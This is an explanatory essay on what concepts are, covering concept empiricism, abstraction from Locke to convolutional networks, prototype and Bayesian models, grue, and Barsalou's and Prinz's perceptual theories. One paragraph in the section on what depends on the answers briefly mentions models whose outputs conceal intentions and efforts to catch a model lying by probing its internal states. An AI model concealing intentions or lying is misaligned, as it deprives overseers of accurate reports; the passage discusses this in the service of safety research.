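# What concepts are: generalisation from perception and the status of internal representations

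## Two claims about concepts and knowledge, and the terms they need

A concept is whatever enables a thinker to treat different things as instances of one kind and to think about that kind. Someone with the concept of a dog can recognise a dog of a breed she has never seen, expect it to bark and wonder whether it dreams. Philosophers have disagreed about what concepts are since antiquity, and psychologists have spent decades measuring how people sort things into categories. More recently, researchers in artificial intelligence have begun to look for concepts inside neural networks, the trained programs used in today's language and image models.

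Two claims recur in these debates, and the first is that concepts are generalisations over perceptual experience. To generalise is to extend to new cases what one learned from particular ones. On this view, a child's concept of a dog is what she carries over to the next dog from those she has seen, heard and stroked. Concept empiricism is the wider view that all concepts derive from perception. Greenberg's *Concept Empiricisms, Ancient and Modern* traces it from Aristotle through Aquinas and Ockham to Locke, Berkeley and Hume, and distinguishes it from the better-known empiricism about justification. Concept empiricists hold a view about what thinking depends on, and can leave open what justifies beliefs.

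The other claim is that knowledge is something an observer ascribes to a whole system to explain or predict what it does, not an item stored inside it. The computer scientist Allen Newell gave this idea its classic form in AI in *The Knowledge Level* (1981). He asked what a system has when it has knowledge, and thought "data structures" was an inadequate answer. He placed knowledge at a level of description above the program and its symbols, and defined it as whatever "can be ascribed to an agent such that its behavior can be computed" on the assumption that the agent acts rationally (quoted in *Knowledge Level Modeling of Agents, Organizations and Technologies*).

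A person can accept either of the two claims and reject the other. The philosopher Jesse Prinz accepts the claim about perception. In his theory, as Greenberg describes it, a person's concept of a dog is a network of perceptual records in long-term memory, with the look of a dog linked to the sound of its bark, and thinking about dogs means reactivating some of those records. In this theory, the concept is in the person's head and does not depend on an observer.

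Daniel Dennett's chess program shows how the opposite combination is possible. An observer may say, with good reason, that the program thinks it should get its queen out early, even though the program contains no representation with that content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) cites the case as a standard objection to inner representations. The ascription helps to predict the program's moves, and it would help just as much if the program had never perceived anything. So someone who takes knowledge to be ascription could still believe that evolution supplied most human concepts ready-made. Jerry Fodor, in his work of the 1970s and early 1980s, rejected both claims. He held that thought runs on word-like symbols in the head and that nearly all the simple ones are innate. Someone could also accept both claims, since a robot's memory might hold structures built up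 from its camera images while "knowledge" remained an observer's description of the robot as a whole. Proof that every human concept grew out of perception would therefore not help settle the dispute about knowledge.

### Three answers to what a concept is

Most cognitive scientists take a concept to be a mental representation. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares concepts to words on a page, because both are physical particulars that carry meaning. Concepts also cause one another to occur when one thought leads to the next. This view helps explain inference. Suppose Sue believes that Dave is taller than Cathy and that Cathy is taller than Ben, and concludes that Dave is taller than Ben. If her beliefs share parts, one for each person and one for "taller", a physical process could use those parts to get from the first two beliefs to the third. The view also explains how a finite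 mind can think an unlimited number of new thoughts, since it can recombine the same parts.

Dennett objects that people believe far more than they have ever represented. Most people believe that zebras in the wild don't wear overcoats, though hardly anyone had considered it before philosophers brought it up. A defender can reply that people work this out on the spot from beliefs they do store, but must then concede that some true ascriptions of belief have no matching inner item. Anyone who holds the representation view can look in a head or a machine for a physical state that recurs when the thinker thinks about dogs and plays a causal role there.

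Michael Dummett and others, drawing on Wittgenstein, answered that a concept is an ability. To have the concept of a cat is to be able to tell cats from other things and to draw certain inferences about them. Dummett's main argument is a regress. Suppose an image comes to mind whenever someone thinks of cats. Something must still connect the image with cats, and if that is a further inner item, the same question arises about it. Critics reply that an ability by itself explains neither the unlimited range of thought nor the steps by which thinking proceeds, and that the obvious way to explain an ability is to describe the representations behind it. The abilities view has an uncomfortable consequence for researchers who look for concepts inside a system. They may find the machinery that makes the ability possible, much as a physiologist may find the muscles and nerves that make cycling possible,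 but they will not find the concept. The direct test for it is performance over a wide range of cases.

Other philosophers identify concepts with abstract objects, usually with what Gottlob Frege called senses, the ways in which a thought can present its object. "George Orwell" and "Eric Blair" name the same man, but a reader can learn something from being told so because the two names present him differently. Christopher Peacocke argues that concepts in this sense cannot be mental representations, since there may be concepts that no human being will ever acquire. His opponents reply by distinguishing types from tokens. An unacquired concept, they say, is a type of representation that no mind has yet produced, just as there are possible words that nobody has yet spoken. They also object that abstract things have no causes or effects, and that "grasping" them is a metaphor that needs explaining.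 If Peacocke is right, concepts are not in anyone's head, and a search for one can at most find the state by which a particular thinker grasps it. Two thinkers could then share a concept even if their inner states were nothing alike, so a mismatch between a brain and a machine would not by itself show that they think with different concepts.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry seems right to resist the suggestion that this dispute is only about a word and could be settled with three labels. Dummett thought it was a mistake from the start to explain thought by inner representations, whereas Fodor thought nothing else could explain it, and new labels would not reconcile them. There are also combined views, such as the view that concepts are representations which we classify by the senses they express.

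Writers also differ in whether they use "concept" for the representation of dogs or for all the information a person draws on when thinking about dogs. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science keeps "concept" for the representation and calls the information "conceptions". It also requires that a concept be able to serve as a recombinable part of deliberate thought. English speakers hear a sharp boundary between the sounds of "r" and "l", but they don't need representations of those sounds that they can use in deliberate thought to do so. The standard is much lower in research on neural networks. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across contexts, whether or not humans have a name for it. An inner state that sorts inputs reliably could meet this standard without meeting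 the encyclopedia's. *From Found to Designed* (2026) applies the stricter psychological standard and concludes that the units researchers have so far recovered from language models fall far short of human concepts.

### Vehicle and content, origin and format

A road map might show a bridge north of a town. The ink and paper are the vehicle, the physical thing that does the representing, and the content is that there is a bridge north of the town. A sentence in a guidebook can have the same content and a quite different vehicle. A vehicle can also differ from what it represents, as when a red line stands for a grey road. If a flood carries off the bridge, the map misrepresents the town even though the ink has not changed. Chemical analysis of the ink would not reveal what the line stands for, because that depends on the map's conventions, how people use it and what the mapmaker surveyed. The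 vehicle might be a pattern of firing neurons in a brain, or a list of numbers in a neural network.

People who study networks often fail to distinguish a representation's content from its vehicle, the state that carries it. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use the word "feature" both for a component of the network and for a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Even when the word refers to a component, it can mean several things, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) distinguishes several of them, from a single neuron to a part of a larger circuit. Which contents a network represents and which of its states carry them are separate questions, so an answer to one can be right while an answer to the other is wrong.

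This distinction divides the claim about perception into two. The claim about origin is that a concept's content, or what it is a concept of, derives from what the thinker perceived or from operations on it. The claim about format concerns the vehicle. Prinz and the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou hold that thought uses the same codes as seeing, hearing and moving, which philosophers call modal representations, and has no separate, amodal code. PhilPapers' *Perception-based theories of concepts* notes that in the most radical version of this claim, even the concepts of truth and of a prime number have a perceptual format.

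On Greenberg's reading, Aristotle accepted that concepts originate in perception but denied that they must be perceptual in format. Perception presents a particular thing, and the thinker abstracts from what is peculiar to it to represent it under a more general aspect. The resulting thought need not be in the code of any sense, just as a surveyor can use words to record what she saw while walking through a town. A representation could also conceivably have a perceptual format without originating in experience. Newborn infants tend to track things with the configuration of a face. If an inborn visual template explains this, the template is such a representation, though it may well be too primitive to count as a concept.

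### A neural network in outline

A neural network consists of layers of simple units that turn input numbers into output numbers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. The output of one layer is the input of the next. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights over many examples to bring the network's outputs closer to the desired ones. The designers choose this procedure, but nobody writes what the network learns into the weights by hand. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, while the numbers the units hold, called activations, change with each input.

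*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) describes a network trained to classify images, in which early layers may respond to edges and later ones to parts of objects. Engineers call such internal encodings representations. Philosophers generally require more than an encoding before they call something a representation.

The activations of a layer form a vector, an ordered list of numbers that we can picture as a point in space. Large language models use vectors of thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show how the methods work. In an invented example, a layer has three units and *d* = (0.6, 0.8, 0) is a direction in its space. To find how far an activation *h* extends along *d*, we multiply the matching numbers and add the results, which gives 0.6*h*₁ + 0.8*h*₂ + 0*h*₃.

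| Input | Activation | Value along *d* |
|---|---|---|
| cat | (2, 1, 3) | 2.0 |
| dog | (0, 3, −1) | 2.4 |
| hammer | (1, −2, 4) | −1.0 |
| lorry | (−2, 1, 1) | −0.4 |

The animals come out positive and the other things negative. No single unit separates the two groups. The first unit is higher for "hammer" than for "dog", the second is the same for "cat" and "lorry", and the third also mixes the groups. The property appears only along a direction that runs across units, and many researchers expect this to be the usual case. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) sets out the simplest version of their hypothesis, in which an activation is a sum of vectors, one for each concept that applies to the input. The vector for "cat" is 2*d* plus a remainder, (0.8, −0.6, 3), which is perpendicular to *d* and so can encode other things about cats. Barez and colleagues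 treat this account as a useful approximation, since researchers have also found representations that don't fit a single straight line.

The researcher finds the direction *d* with a probe, a small classifier that she trains on activations labelled "animal" or "not an animal" and then tests on words it was not trained on. If the probe succeeds, this shows only that the activations contain information that distinguishes animals from other things. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, the network itself may not use that information.

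To find out whether it does, the researcher intervenes. She takes the activation for "hammer", adds 3*d*, which gives (2.8, 0.4, 4) and a value along *d* of 2.0, and lets the network continue. If it completes "The hammer needs" with "feeding" instead of "a new handle", later layers respond to the change in a way that fits the label. If the output stays the same, later layers may not use this direction. It may also be one of several places where the network encodes the same property. Barez and colleagues raise this complication about directions for refusing a request.

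### What depends on the answers

Suppose a probe or a brain scanner picks out a state that occurs when, and only when, the subject deals with dogs. On the representation view, this state may be the concept of a dog, and the next step is to find out what it does. On the abilities view, the state is a clue to how the subject manages a task, and whether the subject has the concept depends on how well it copes with unusual dogs, toy dogs and questions about dogs. So two people can agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the state is the concept.

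The disagreement matters in practice because some researchers want to make models safer by examining their internal states for something like beliefs and intentions. Barez and colleagues argue that one has to look inside a model to find intentions that its outputs conceal, or to verify that it lacks a dangerous capability, since behavioural tests can only confirm that a capability is present. Williams and colleagues describe attempts to catch a model lying by comparing its inner "beliefs" with its outputs. This comparison is easy to understand if a belief is an inner state. But if we ascribe belief and knowledge to the whole system, there may be no single state to compare, as there was none for the chess program's opinion about its queen. A hidden belief would then have to show up in the wider pattern of what the system does or would do.

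If all concepts derive from perception, then whatever inner state responds to "dog" in a model trained only on text is not a concept of dogs, however well the model uses the word. Williams and colleagues leave open whether language models represent facts about things in the world or only the properties of words and which words occur together. A probe alone cannot settle this, because the same direction could separate "dog" from "hammer" in either case.

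## How a general concept can be formed from particular perceptions

If a child's concept of a dog comes from perception, some process must take her from perceiving particular dogs, each with a definite size and colour, to having a concept that covers all dogs. Philosophers and psychologists have proposed several such processes, which differ in their inputs, steps and outputs.

### Leaving out the differences

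Locke gave the oldest of these proposals its classic form in *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding, Volume 2*. He starts with an infant whose ideas of her nurse and her mother are like pictures of those two people alone. Later she notices that many other beings resemble them in shape and in other ways. She takes her ideas of Peter, James, Mary and Jane, leaves out what is peculiar to each and keeps what all four have in common. The result is her general idea of a human being, which also fits people she has not met. She can repeat the step to form the idea of an animal, leaving out the human shape and keeping body, life, sense and spontaneous motion. If she continues, she eventually reaches "being" and "thing", which apply to everything because almost nothing is left in them.

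In modern terms, the child takes the intersection of several sets of qualities. The result depends on which qualities she has noticed. Locke describes a child who has noticed only the bright yellow of gold and so calls the same colour in a peacock's tail "gold". Another child, who has also noticed that gold is heavy, will not make that mistake.

Intersections also lose features easily. One three-legged dog removes "four legs" from the idea of a dog, and after enough odd cases the remaining features may fit cats as well. The same problem affects what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the classical theory, on which a concept such as "bachelor" consists of simpler concepts ("unmarried", "man") that together define it. The theory is attractive because it uses the same parts to explain how people acquire the concept, how they apply it and what it refers to. But for most everyday words,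 nobody has found a definition that also works for the odd cases.

### A triangle of no particular kind

Berkeley, in *A Treatise Concerning the Principles of Human Knowledge*, objected that an idea formed this way could not exist. He quoted Locke's claim that the general idea of a triangle must be neither equilateral, isosceles nor scalene, "but all and none of these at once". Berkeley asked readers to look for such an idea in their own minds, and plainly expected them to find none. He also doubted that children must put together "numberless inconsistencies" before they can talk about their sugar-plums and rattles.

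Tillas (2014), in *How Do Ideas Become General in their Signification?*, suggests that Locke should have described a procedure that leaves out whatever differs between triangles. The resulting idea is of none of the three kinds, though it can represent all of them. This removes the contradiction, but a difficulty remains if ideas are mental images, because any triangle that someone pictures has a definite shape. Hume, in *Of abstract ideas*, also argued that one cannot take away a line's length and still have the line. These arguments are strong against general images but much weaker against other kinds of general representation, such as the word "triangle", which can represent triangles without having angles itself.

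Berkeley proposed that a particular idea becomes general through the way a thinker uses it. Suppose a geometer proves that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles while looking at a right-angled isosceles triangle. The proof does not rely on the right angle or the equal sides, so it holds for all triangles. The geometer can therefore reach a general conclusion from one particular figure, without a general image. Berkeley did accept that a person can consider a figure merely as triangular, without attending to its angles or the relations between its sides. This was a large concession to Locke, whose account needed little more than this kind of selective attention.

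According to Hume, habit stops a thinker from being misled by the particular case she has in mind. When people find a resemblance among several objects, they give them one name and form a habit. When they later hear the name, they think of one of the objects, and the habit makes them ready to recall the others. Someone who pictures an equilateral triangle and hears that all the angles of a triangle are equal will soon think of scalene triangles and reject the claim. The same picture can serve for "figure", "regular figure" and "triangle", so the habits must be what distinguishes these concepts. This account also gives an answer to Dummett's question of what connects an image with the things it stands for.

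Hume could not explain how the right counterexample comes to mind at the right moment, and he attributed it to "a kind of magical faculty in the soul". Collier (2005), in *Hume and cognitive science*, interprets the rest of his account as a theory that people think with stored examples, and notes that a version of it still has defenders in cognitive science.

### Does abstraction presuppose the concept?

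To abstract whiteness from chalk and snow, a learner has to compare the chalk with the snow and not with a lump of coal. If she picks those two because both are white, she already has the concept the comparison was meant to give her. Tillas calls this the circularity worry.

In the 1950s, the philosopher Peter Geach argued more broadly against what he called abstractionism, the view that people acquire a concept by attending to one recurring feature of experience and ignoring the rest. A red pane of glass does not have one visible feature that makes it red and another that makes it coloured, so attending to its colour cannot determine which concept the learner acquires. Attending to it *as red* seems to require the concept of red already. Geach also asked what recurring feature of experience could supply the concepts "not" and "or". He concluded that the mind makes its concepts rather than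 finding them in what it perceives.

An invented device that has no concepts can be used to test the charge of circularity. It registers the brightness and size of each thing on scales from 0 to 10 and pairs each thing with its nearest neighbour, where distance is the difference in brightness plus the difference in size.

| Thing | Brightness | Size |
|---|---|---|
| piece of chalk | 9 | 1 |
| snowfield | 9 | 8 |
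| lump of coal | 1 | 1 |
| slate roof | 1 | 8 |

The chalk is 7 units from the snowfield and 8 from the coal, so the device pairs the chalk with the snowfield, which is also white, and the coal with the roof. It does this without a concept of white. The strong form of the circularity charge therefore fails, because a process can respond to a shared feature without representing it as a kind.

Now suppose the device counts each unit of size twice. The chalk is then 14 units from the snowfield and still 8 from the coal, so the device groups the small things together. So something must fix the scales before the device makes its first comparison. Laurence and Margolis similarly argue in *Abstraction and the Origin of General Ideas* that abstraction works on an innate space of finely graded qualities, and that at least some general representations must therefore be innate. A follower of Locke could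 reply that a sense organ tuned to brightness is not yet a concept. Neither view explains how we form the concepts "not" and "or", because there seems to be no scale on which their examples could lie close together.

### Prototypes, exemplars and distance

Hume observed in a footnote that blue is more like green than like scarlet, although simple colours have no parts to share. If things can resemble each other to different degrees without sharing a part, a concept could be based on similarity even if no quality is common to all its instances. In the 1970s, experiments by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues supported this idea. People judge a robin to be a better example of a bird than a penguin is, and they agree more quickly that a robin is a bird. A definition of "bird" gives no reason to expect these differences, since robins and penguins meet it equally.

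In prototype models, the learner forms a concept by averaging the members of a category as she meets them, which gives her a summary of their typical features. She then assigns a new thing to the category with the nearest summary. A three-legged dog shifts the average slightly, whereas Locke's procedure would have removed the feature of having four legs. In exemplar models, which Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer introduced in 1978 and Robert Nosofsky developed in the 1980s, the learner stores the individual members instead of a summary and compares a new thing with all of them. A prototype resembles Locke's stored general idea, while a store of exemplars resembles the particular ideas that Hume thought we keep ready to recall.

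Both kinds of model need a rule that turns distance into similarity. Roger Shepard proposed in 1987 that similarity falls exponentially:

s = exp(−c·d)

Here *d* is the distance between two things in a psychological space, which researchers construct from people's judgements or from how often people confuse one thing with another. The constant *c* sets how steeply similarity falls with distance. With *c* = 1, similarity is 1 at distance 0, about 0.37 at distance 1 and about 0.05 at distance 3. Shepard found curves of this shape in data from people and animals on colours, shapes and sounds.

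He also offered a reason for the shape. An animal that has eaten one good berry does not know how wide the range of good berries is, because many ranges would include the one it ate. A berry that is almost the same falls inside nearly all of those ranges, and a very different one falls inside only the widest. Averaging over the possible ranges gives a curve close to an exponential. On this account, the animal may see clearly that two berries differ but does not know where the range of good ones ends.

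The two models can disagree about the same case. Suppose a forager knows two edible mushrooms, with caps 2 and 8 centimetres wide, and two poisonous ones, with caps 6 and 10 centimetres wide. She finds a new one with a 5-centimetre cap. The edible average is 5 and the poisonous average is 8, so a prototype model with *c* = 1 gives similarities of 1 and 0.05, or a 95% chance of calling the mushroom edible. An exemplar model adds up the similarities to the stored cases. The edible ones are both 3 centimetres away and contribute 0.05 each, about 0.10 in all. The poisonous ones are 1 and 5 centimetres away and contribute 0.37 and less than 0.01, about 0.37 in all. The chance of calling the mushroom poisonous is 0.37 ÷ 0.47, or 79%.

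Laboratory results do not consistently favour one model. In 1968 Michael Posner and Steven Keele trained people on distorted versions of a few dot patterns without showing them the originals. The participants later classified the originals about as well as the patterns they had studied. They could have extracted a prototype, but an exemplar model predicts much the same result because each original is similar to all its distortions. Nosofsky's exemplar model often fits data on small artificial categories better than a model based on a single average. It is less clear that people store every example they meet of an everyday category such as dogs.

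His model is also relevant to the example of the chalk and the snow, because it gives each dimension a weight that learning can change. If a teacher keeps correcting a learner for grouping things by size, the weight on size falls and the weight on brightness rises. The learner still needs some dimensions to start with.

### Counting the cases a word might cover

Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths turned Shepard's reasoning about ranges into a general theory in 2001. Their learner starts with a set of hypotheses about which things a word covers and a prior probability for each. She updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as she sees examples. To judge how likely a new thing is to fall under the word, she adds up the updated probabilities of the hypotheses that include it.

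The theory's most distinctive part is the size principle. If a speaker picks examples at random from the things a word covers, a word with |h| instances gives each of them a chance of 1/|h|. For *n* independent examples that all fit, the probability of the hypothesis is

P(h | examples) ∝ P(h) × (1/|h|)ⁿ

so small hypotheses gain on large ones with each example.

Suppose a child hears a new word applied to a Dalmatian. She knows of 50 dogs, 5 of them Dalmatians, and starts out thinking the word is ten times as likely to mean "dog" as "Dalmatian", perhaps because people say "dog" more often than they name a breed. The probability of any particular Dalmatian being the example is 1/5 if the word means "Dalmatian" and 1/50 if it means "dog", so each Dalmatian she hears named multiplies the odds in favour of "Dalmatian" by ten.

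| Dalmatians named so far | Odds | Chance that the word covers a terrier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 to 1 for "dog" | 91% |
| 1 | even | 50% |
| 2 | 10 to 1 for "Dalmatian" | 9% |
| 3 | 100 to 1 for "Dalmatian" | 1% |

Three Dalmatians in a row are compatible with the meaning "dog", but they count against it because they would be a strange coincidence if the speaker were choosing from all fifty dogs. The model's generalisation is therefore uncertain and graded after one example, and close to a rule after three. A plain similarity model would need an extra mechanism to narrow its boundary in this way.

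The argument depends on how the examples were chosen. If someone pointed at whichever animals walked past and said whether the word applied, both hypotheses would predict "yes" for each Dalmatian and the odds would stay at 10 to 1 for "dog". Fei Xu and Tenenbaum tested the main prediction in 2007 with adults and with three- and four-year-olds. After one example, both groups extended a new word to other dogs fairly often, but after three examples of one breed, they mostly kept to that breed. John Spencer and colleagues objected in 2011 that the effect disappeared when people saw the examples one after another instead of side by side. Molly Lewis and Michael Frank then ran a series of replications, published in 2018, and found the effect with both presentations.

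The theory does not fully explain where concepts come from. "Dog" and "Dalmatian" are among its inputs, so it explains how a learner chooses between candidate categories but not how she acquired them. Xu and Tenenbaum built their candidates by clustering pictures according to people's similarity ratings, so the candidates still depend on similarity and the space it requires.

### Transforming the differences away

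In all these models, someone has already described the world in convenient terms such as brightness, cap width or breed. But the eye receives patterns of light, and two pictures of the same triangle at different angles may have very few points of light in common. In *Empiricism without magic*, Buckner (2018) argues that deep convolutional neural networks, which then dominated image recognition, show how a system could get from such patterns to general categories. He calls this process transformational abstraction.

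The obstacle is what engineers call nuisance variation, which means changes in position, size, angle or lighting that alter a picture but not what it shows. A learner cannot remove these changes in the way Locke proposed, because no pixel contains the angle. A convolutional network instead computes new quantities that vary less with these changes. A row of six pixels, with 0 for dark and 1 for light, is enough to show how.

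- Picture A is 0 0 1 1 1 1.
- Picture B is 0 0 0 0 1 1.
- Picture C is 0 0 0 0 0 0.

A and B each show an edge, in different places, and C shows none. B differs from A in two pixels and from C in two pixels, so comparing raw pixels gives no reason to group A and B together. The network applies the same small filter everywhere, here subtracting from each pixel its left-hand neighbour. This gives 0 1 0 0 0 for A, 0 0 0 1 0 for B and all zeros for C. The network then sets any negative results to zero and takes the largest value, a step called pooling. The outputs are 1 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. They no longer depend on where the edge is, although the network did not delete any part of the picture.

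A real network learns its filters in training and pools over small patches. Its early layers detect edges and its later layers detect parts of objects, and the pooling lets each stage tolerate a wider range of positions and angles than the one before.

Buckner thinks this reconciles Locke with Berkeley and Hume. The late layers of such a network hold something like Locke's general idea, a state that is much the same whichever triangle the picture shows. Berkeley's objection does not apply to this state, because it is a list of numbers and need not have angles. Yet the network reaches the state only by processing particular triangles, which correspond to points within the region of its space that covers triangles in general. Related networks work in the opposite direction and generate a picture with definite angles from such a point, which would be one way to produce Hume's counterexamples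 on demand. Buckner also claims that this kind of processing is better suited than earlier network models to describe how the brain abstracts.

In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues raised a well-known difficulty using pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They showed these to people and to networks trained on ordinary photographs. When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape about 96% of the time, compared with about 22% for a standard convolutional network. The network had apparently discarded variation in shape and kept the texture. Sara Beery and colleagues had found a similar weakness involving backgrounds in 2018. Networks that recognised animals well in photographs from some wildlife cameras did much worse on photographs from cameras in new places.

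In 2025, Tom Burgert and colleagues revised the first of these findings. They argued that pictures with conflicting cues are a poor measure of what a network relies on, because they force a choice between cues. When they instead suppressed shape, texture and colour one at a time, they found that convolutional networks trained on ordinary photographs depend mainly on local shape, such as the outlines of small parts. Networks trained on satellite images relied more on texture, and those trained on medical images more on colour. Newer designs and training methods also made networks for ordinary photographs less dependent on local shape. So the mechanism Buckner describes does cancel some variation, but which variation depends on the data and the training. This is probably as it should be, because whether a difference can be ignored depends on the concept. Reflection, for example, can be ignored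 when recognising triangles but not when telling "b" from "d".

Geach's worry also applies to these networks, because they learned from pictures that people had already labelled "cat" or "elephant", so the training examples already reflected human concepts. Later methods use no labels and instead train a network to give similar outputs for two altered copies of one picture. But the designers still choose the alterations, such as cropping or a change of colour, and so decide which differences the network should learn to ignore. Other critics, drawing on Husserl and Quine, argue that grouping by similarity yields only patches of cat-like appearance. They say that to represent cats, a system must also be able to count them and to ask whether this is the same cat as yesterday's.

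Things can also belong together without looking alike. Wu (2025), in *From Dionysius Emerges Apollo*, presents a model that learns from sequences and groups items by the contexts they appear in. It first joins elements that often occur together into chunks. When different chunks appear in similar contexts, it treats them as values of one variable, and it then looks for new chunks that contain the variable. From "pour tea drink" and "pour milk drink", it could form a category of things that come between pouring and drinking, though tea and milk differ in colour and taste. People in Wu's experiments also learned abstract patterns of this sort and applied them to new sequences. The model allows a learner to abstract from shared context as well as shared appearance, and perhaps to form some of Geach's relational concepts, but it assumes that a shared context is a good reason to group things.

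### Why examples are never enough

Nelson Goodman showed in the 1950s that some such assumption is unavoidable. A thing is "grue" if someone examines it before 2050 and it is green, or if nobody examines it before 2050 and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the first implies that an emerald dug up in 2051 will be green, and the second that it will be blue.

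Goodman argued that "grue" can't be dismissed just because its definition mentions a date, since which words need a date depends on which words one starts with. If "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue if examined before 2050, otherwise green) are the basic words, then "green" needs a date, because it means grue if examined before 2050 and otherwise bleen. His own solution was that people should prefer "green" because they have used it successfully in many earlier predictions. This is a sensible practice, but it is little help to an infant, who has no such record.

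Seeing more green emeralds does not help a learner decide between "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". Suppose a Bayesian learner starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 for the first. Each green emerald has the same probability under both hypotheses, so after a million of them the odds are still 1,000 to 1, and the preference for green comes entirely from the prior.

Tom Mitchell made the corresponding point about machine learning in 1980: a learner can only guess about new cases unless it prefers some generalisations over others that fit the same examples. Whatever produces this preference is called an inductive bias. For example, three yes-or-no features allow 8 kinds of object, and there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to divide these into members and non-members of a category. If a teacher tells the learner whether each of 5 kinds belongs, 2³ = 8 categories still fit everything the teacher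 said. Each of the 3 remaining kinds belongs to exactly 4 of those 8 categories, so a learner with no preference among them can do no better than chance on those kinds.

The pictures of cats with elephant skin are a practical case of Goodman's problem. In ordinary photographs, cat shapes and cat fur nearly always occur together, so "cat-shaped" and "cat-furred" fit the training examples about equally well and give different answers only for kinds of pictures missing from the training set. Geirhos and colleagues changed the outcome by retraining the network on pictures with randomly altered textures, after which its answers matched the shape 81% of the time. The new examples ruled out one rival generalisation but left countless others untested.

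A bias need not be a concept. A convolutional network applies the same filter at every position, so even before training it tends to treat an edge on the left like an edge on the right, without representing left, right or sameness. Evolution could have built similar biases into brains, and earlier learning could add more. Empiricists can accept all of this and still hold that concepts come from perception, as long as the biases are not themselves concepts.

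## Whether concepts are stored in perceptual form

Even if someone learned what bicycles are by seeing and riding them, her brain could store the concept either in the modal codes of perception and movement or in a separate, amodal code. Most cognitive scientists of the later twentieth century assumed an amodal code, which suited the logic and programming languages they took as models. Barsalou (1999) developed a detailed modal alternative in *Perceptual symbol systems*.

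### From a first bicycle to a concept

A child sees her first bicycle leaning against a wall, and neurons in the visual areas of her brain respond to its edges, colours and position. When she attends to the front wheel, her attention favours the neurons that respond to its round shape over those that respond to its colour or to the wall, and her memory stores a record of the favoured activity. Barsalou calls such a record a perceptual symbol. It is a small part of a past brain state that can become active again when no wheel is present. It is not a picture, and the child need not be conscious of it.

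Because the record is partial, it can also be general. Berkeley objected that nobody can form an image of a triangle of no particular kind. Barsalou accepts that a conscious image may need a definite orientation, but points out that some visual neurons respond to lines of any length or angle. Others might respond to corners of any width. Three neurons of each kind, joined in the right way, would represent any triangle.

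The child then looks at the handlebars, the saddle and the pedals, and her memory arranges the records according to where the parts are. The layout has a place for the saddle, and her memory attaches a record of this particular saddle to it. A second bicycle reminds her of the first, so she looks in the same places and attaches new records to them. Links between the records of one bicycle let her recall that bicycle, while records that compete for the same place inhibit one another. Links grow stronger with frequent use. Barsalou calls this arrangement a frame. Once she learns to ride, the frame also includes the push of the pedals, the ticking of the wheel and the fear of falling.

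The frame and the simulations she can produce from it make up a simulator, which Barsalou identifies with the concept. To think of a bicycle, she activates the general layout and then a few of its places, and the most strongly linked records fill them. Talk of a race makes narrow tyres and low handlebars more likely. The result is a sketchy and partly inaccurate re-creation of what it is like to perceive a bicycle. She can use the simulator to classify things. Something counts as a bicycle if her simulator can produce a good enough simulation of it, so she may classify the first tandem she sees as a bicycle. She can also use the simulator to draw inferences, such as expecting a saddle further back when she sees a front wheel behind a hedge.

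The theory also covers words. The child's memory of the word "bicycle" is a perceptual record, formed from hearing and later reading it. This record becomes linked to the whole bicycle simulator, while the word "saddle" becomes linked to one place in that simulator's frame. When someone tells her that a bicycle is lying in a ditch, the words activate simulators, and she uses the grammar to combine the simulations.

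This is a theory about format, as a comparison with printed words shows. If we turn the printed word "bicycle" upside down, its meaning doesn't change, but if the child turns her simulated bicycle upside down, she represents an upside-down bicycle. Amodal symbols are like the printed word because their shape has no systematic relation to what they stand for.

Barsalou also gives a role to association areas, which combine signals from several senses. Following the neurologist Antonio Damasio, he thinks these areas hold something like instructions for reactivating the perceptual records, but he denies that they ever hold a complete replacement for those records. He leaves several questions open, including why attention settles on some features rather than others and how the brain divides the world into categories. His theory therefore needs an inductive bias as much as any other account of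 learning does.

### Prinz's stand-ins

Prinz accepts most of this picture but identifies the concept with a different part of it. In his dissertation, *Perceptual Cognition*, he called concepts "proxytypes", which he defined as collections of stored perceptual representations of features that members of a category typically have. A cyclist's whole network of memories of bicycles is too large for working memory, which holds what she is thinking about at the moment, so she calls up a few memories to stand in for bicycles. If she is looking for her own bicycle outside a station, she may recall its blue frame and basket. Without such a context, she recalls the features she has encountered most often. Metapsychology's review of Prinz's 2002 book, *Furnishing the Mind*, quotes his view that thinking is "a matter of redeploying perceptual representation off-line".

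For Barsalou the concept is the whole simulator, whereas for Prinz it is the small part that comes to mind. *The Proxytype Theory of Concepts* (2012) explains why Prinz can still say that a person has one concept of a dog although she uses different stand-ins on different days. The stand-ins all come from one network, which she built up through her experience with dogs.

In *Concept Empiricism, Content, and Compositionality*, Rice (2013) doubts that a stand-in can refer to a whole category. Prinz holds that a concept refers to the things that reliably activate it, provided that things of this kind also caused it to form. Rice imagines Alice, who has met only Great Danes. A Chihuahua is unlikely to activate any of her stand-ins for dogs, so by Prinz's rule they refer only to Great Danes. Prinz (2005) had already suggested a way round this problem. He wrote that dogs in general reliably lead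 a person to use her network of dog memories, and that each memory in it refers to whatever the network detects. Rice objects that the whole network is never active at once, and that Prinz has not explained how a memory could acquire its reference from the network it came from. The suggestion also moves Prinz closer to Barsalou, since the whole network then determines what the person is thinking about.

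### Delays in switching between senses

If thinking about a blender's noise uses the auditory system, quirks of perception should also appear in thought. One such quirk, which Charles Spence and colleagues reported in 2000, was that people detected a signal more slowly when the previous signal had come through another sense, for example when a tone followed a light.

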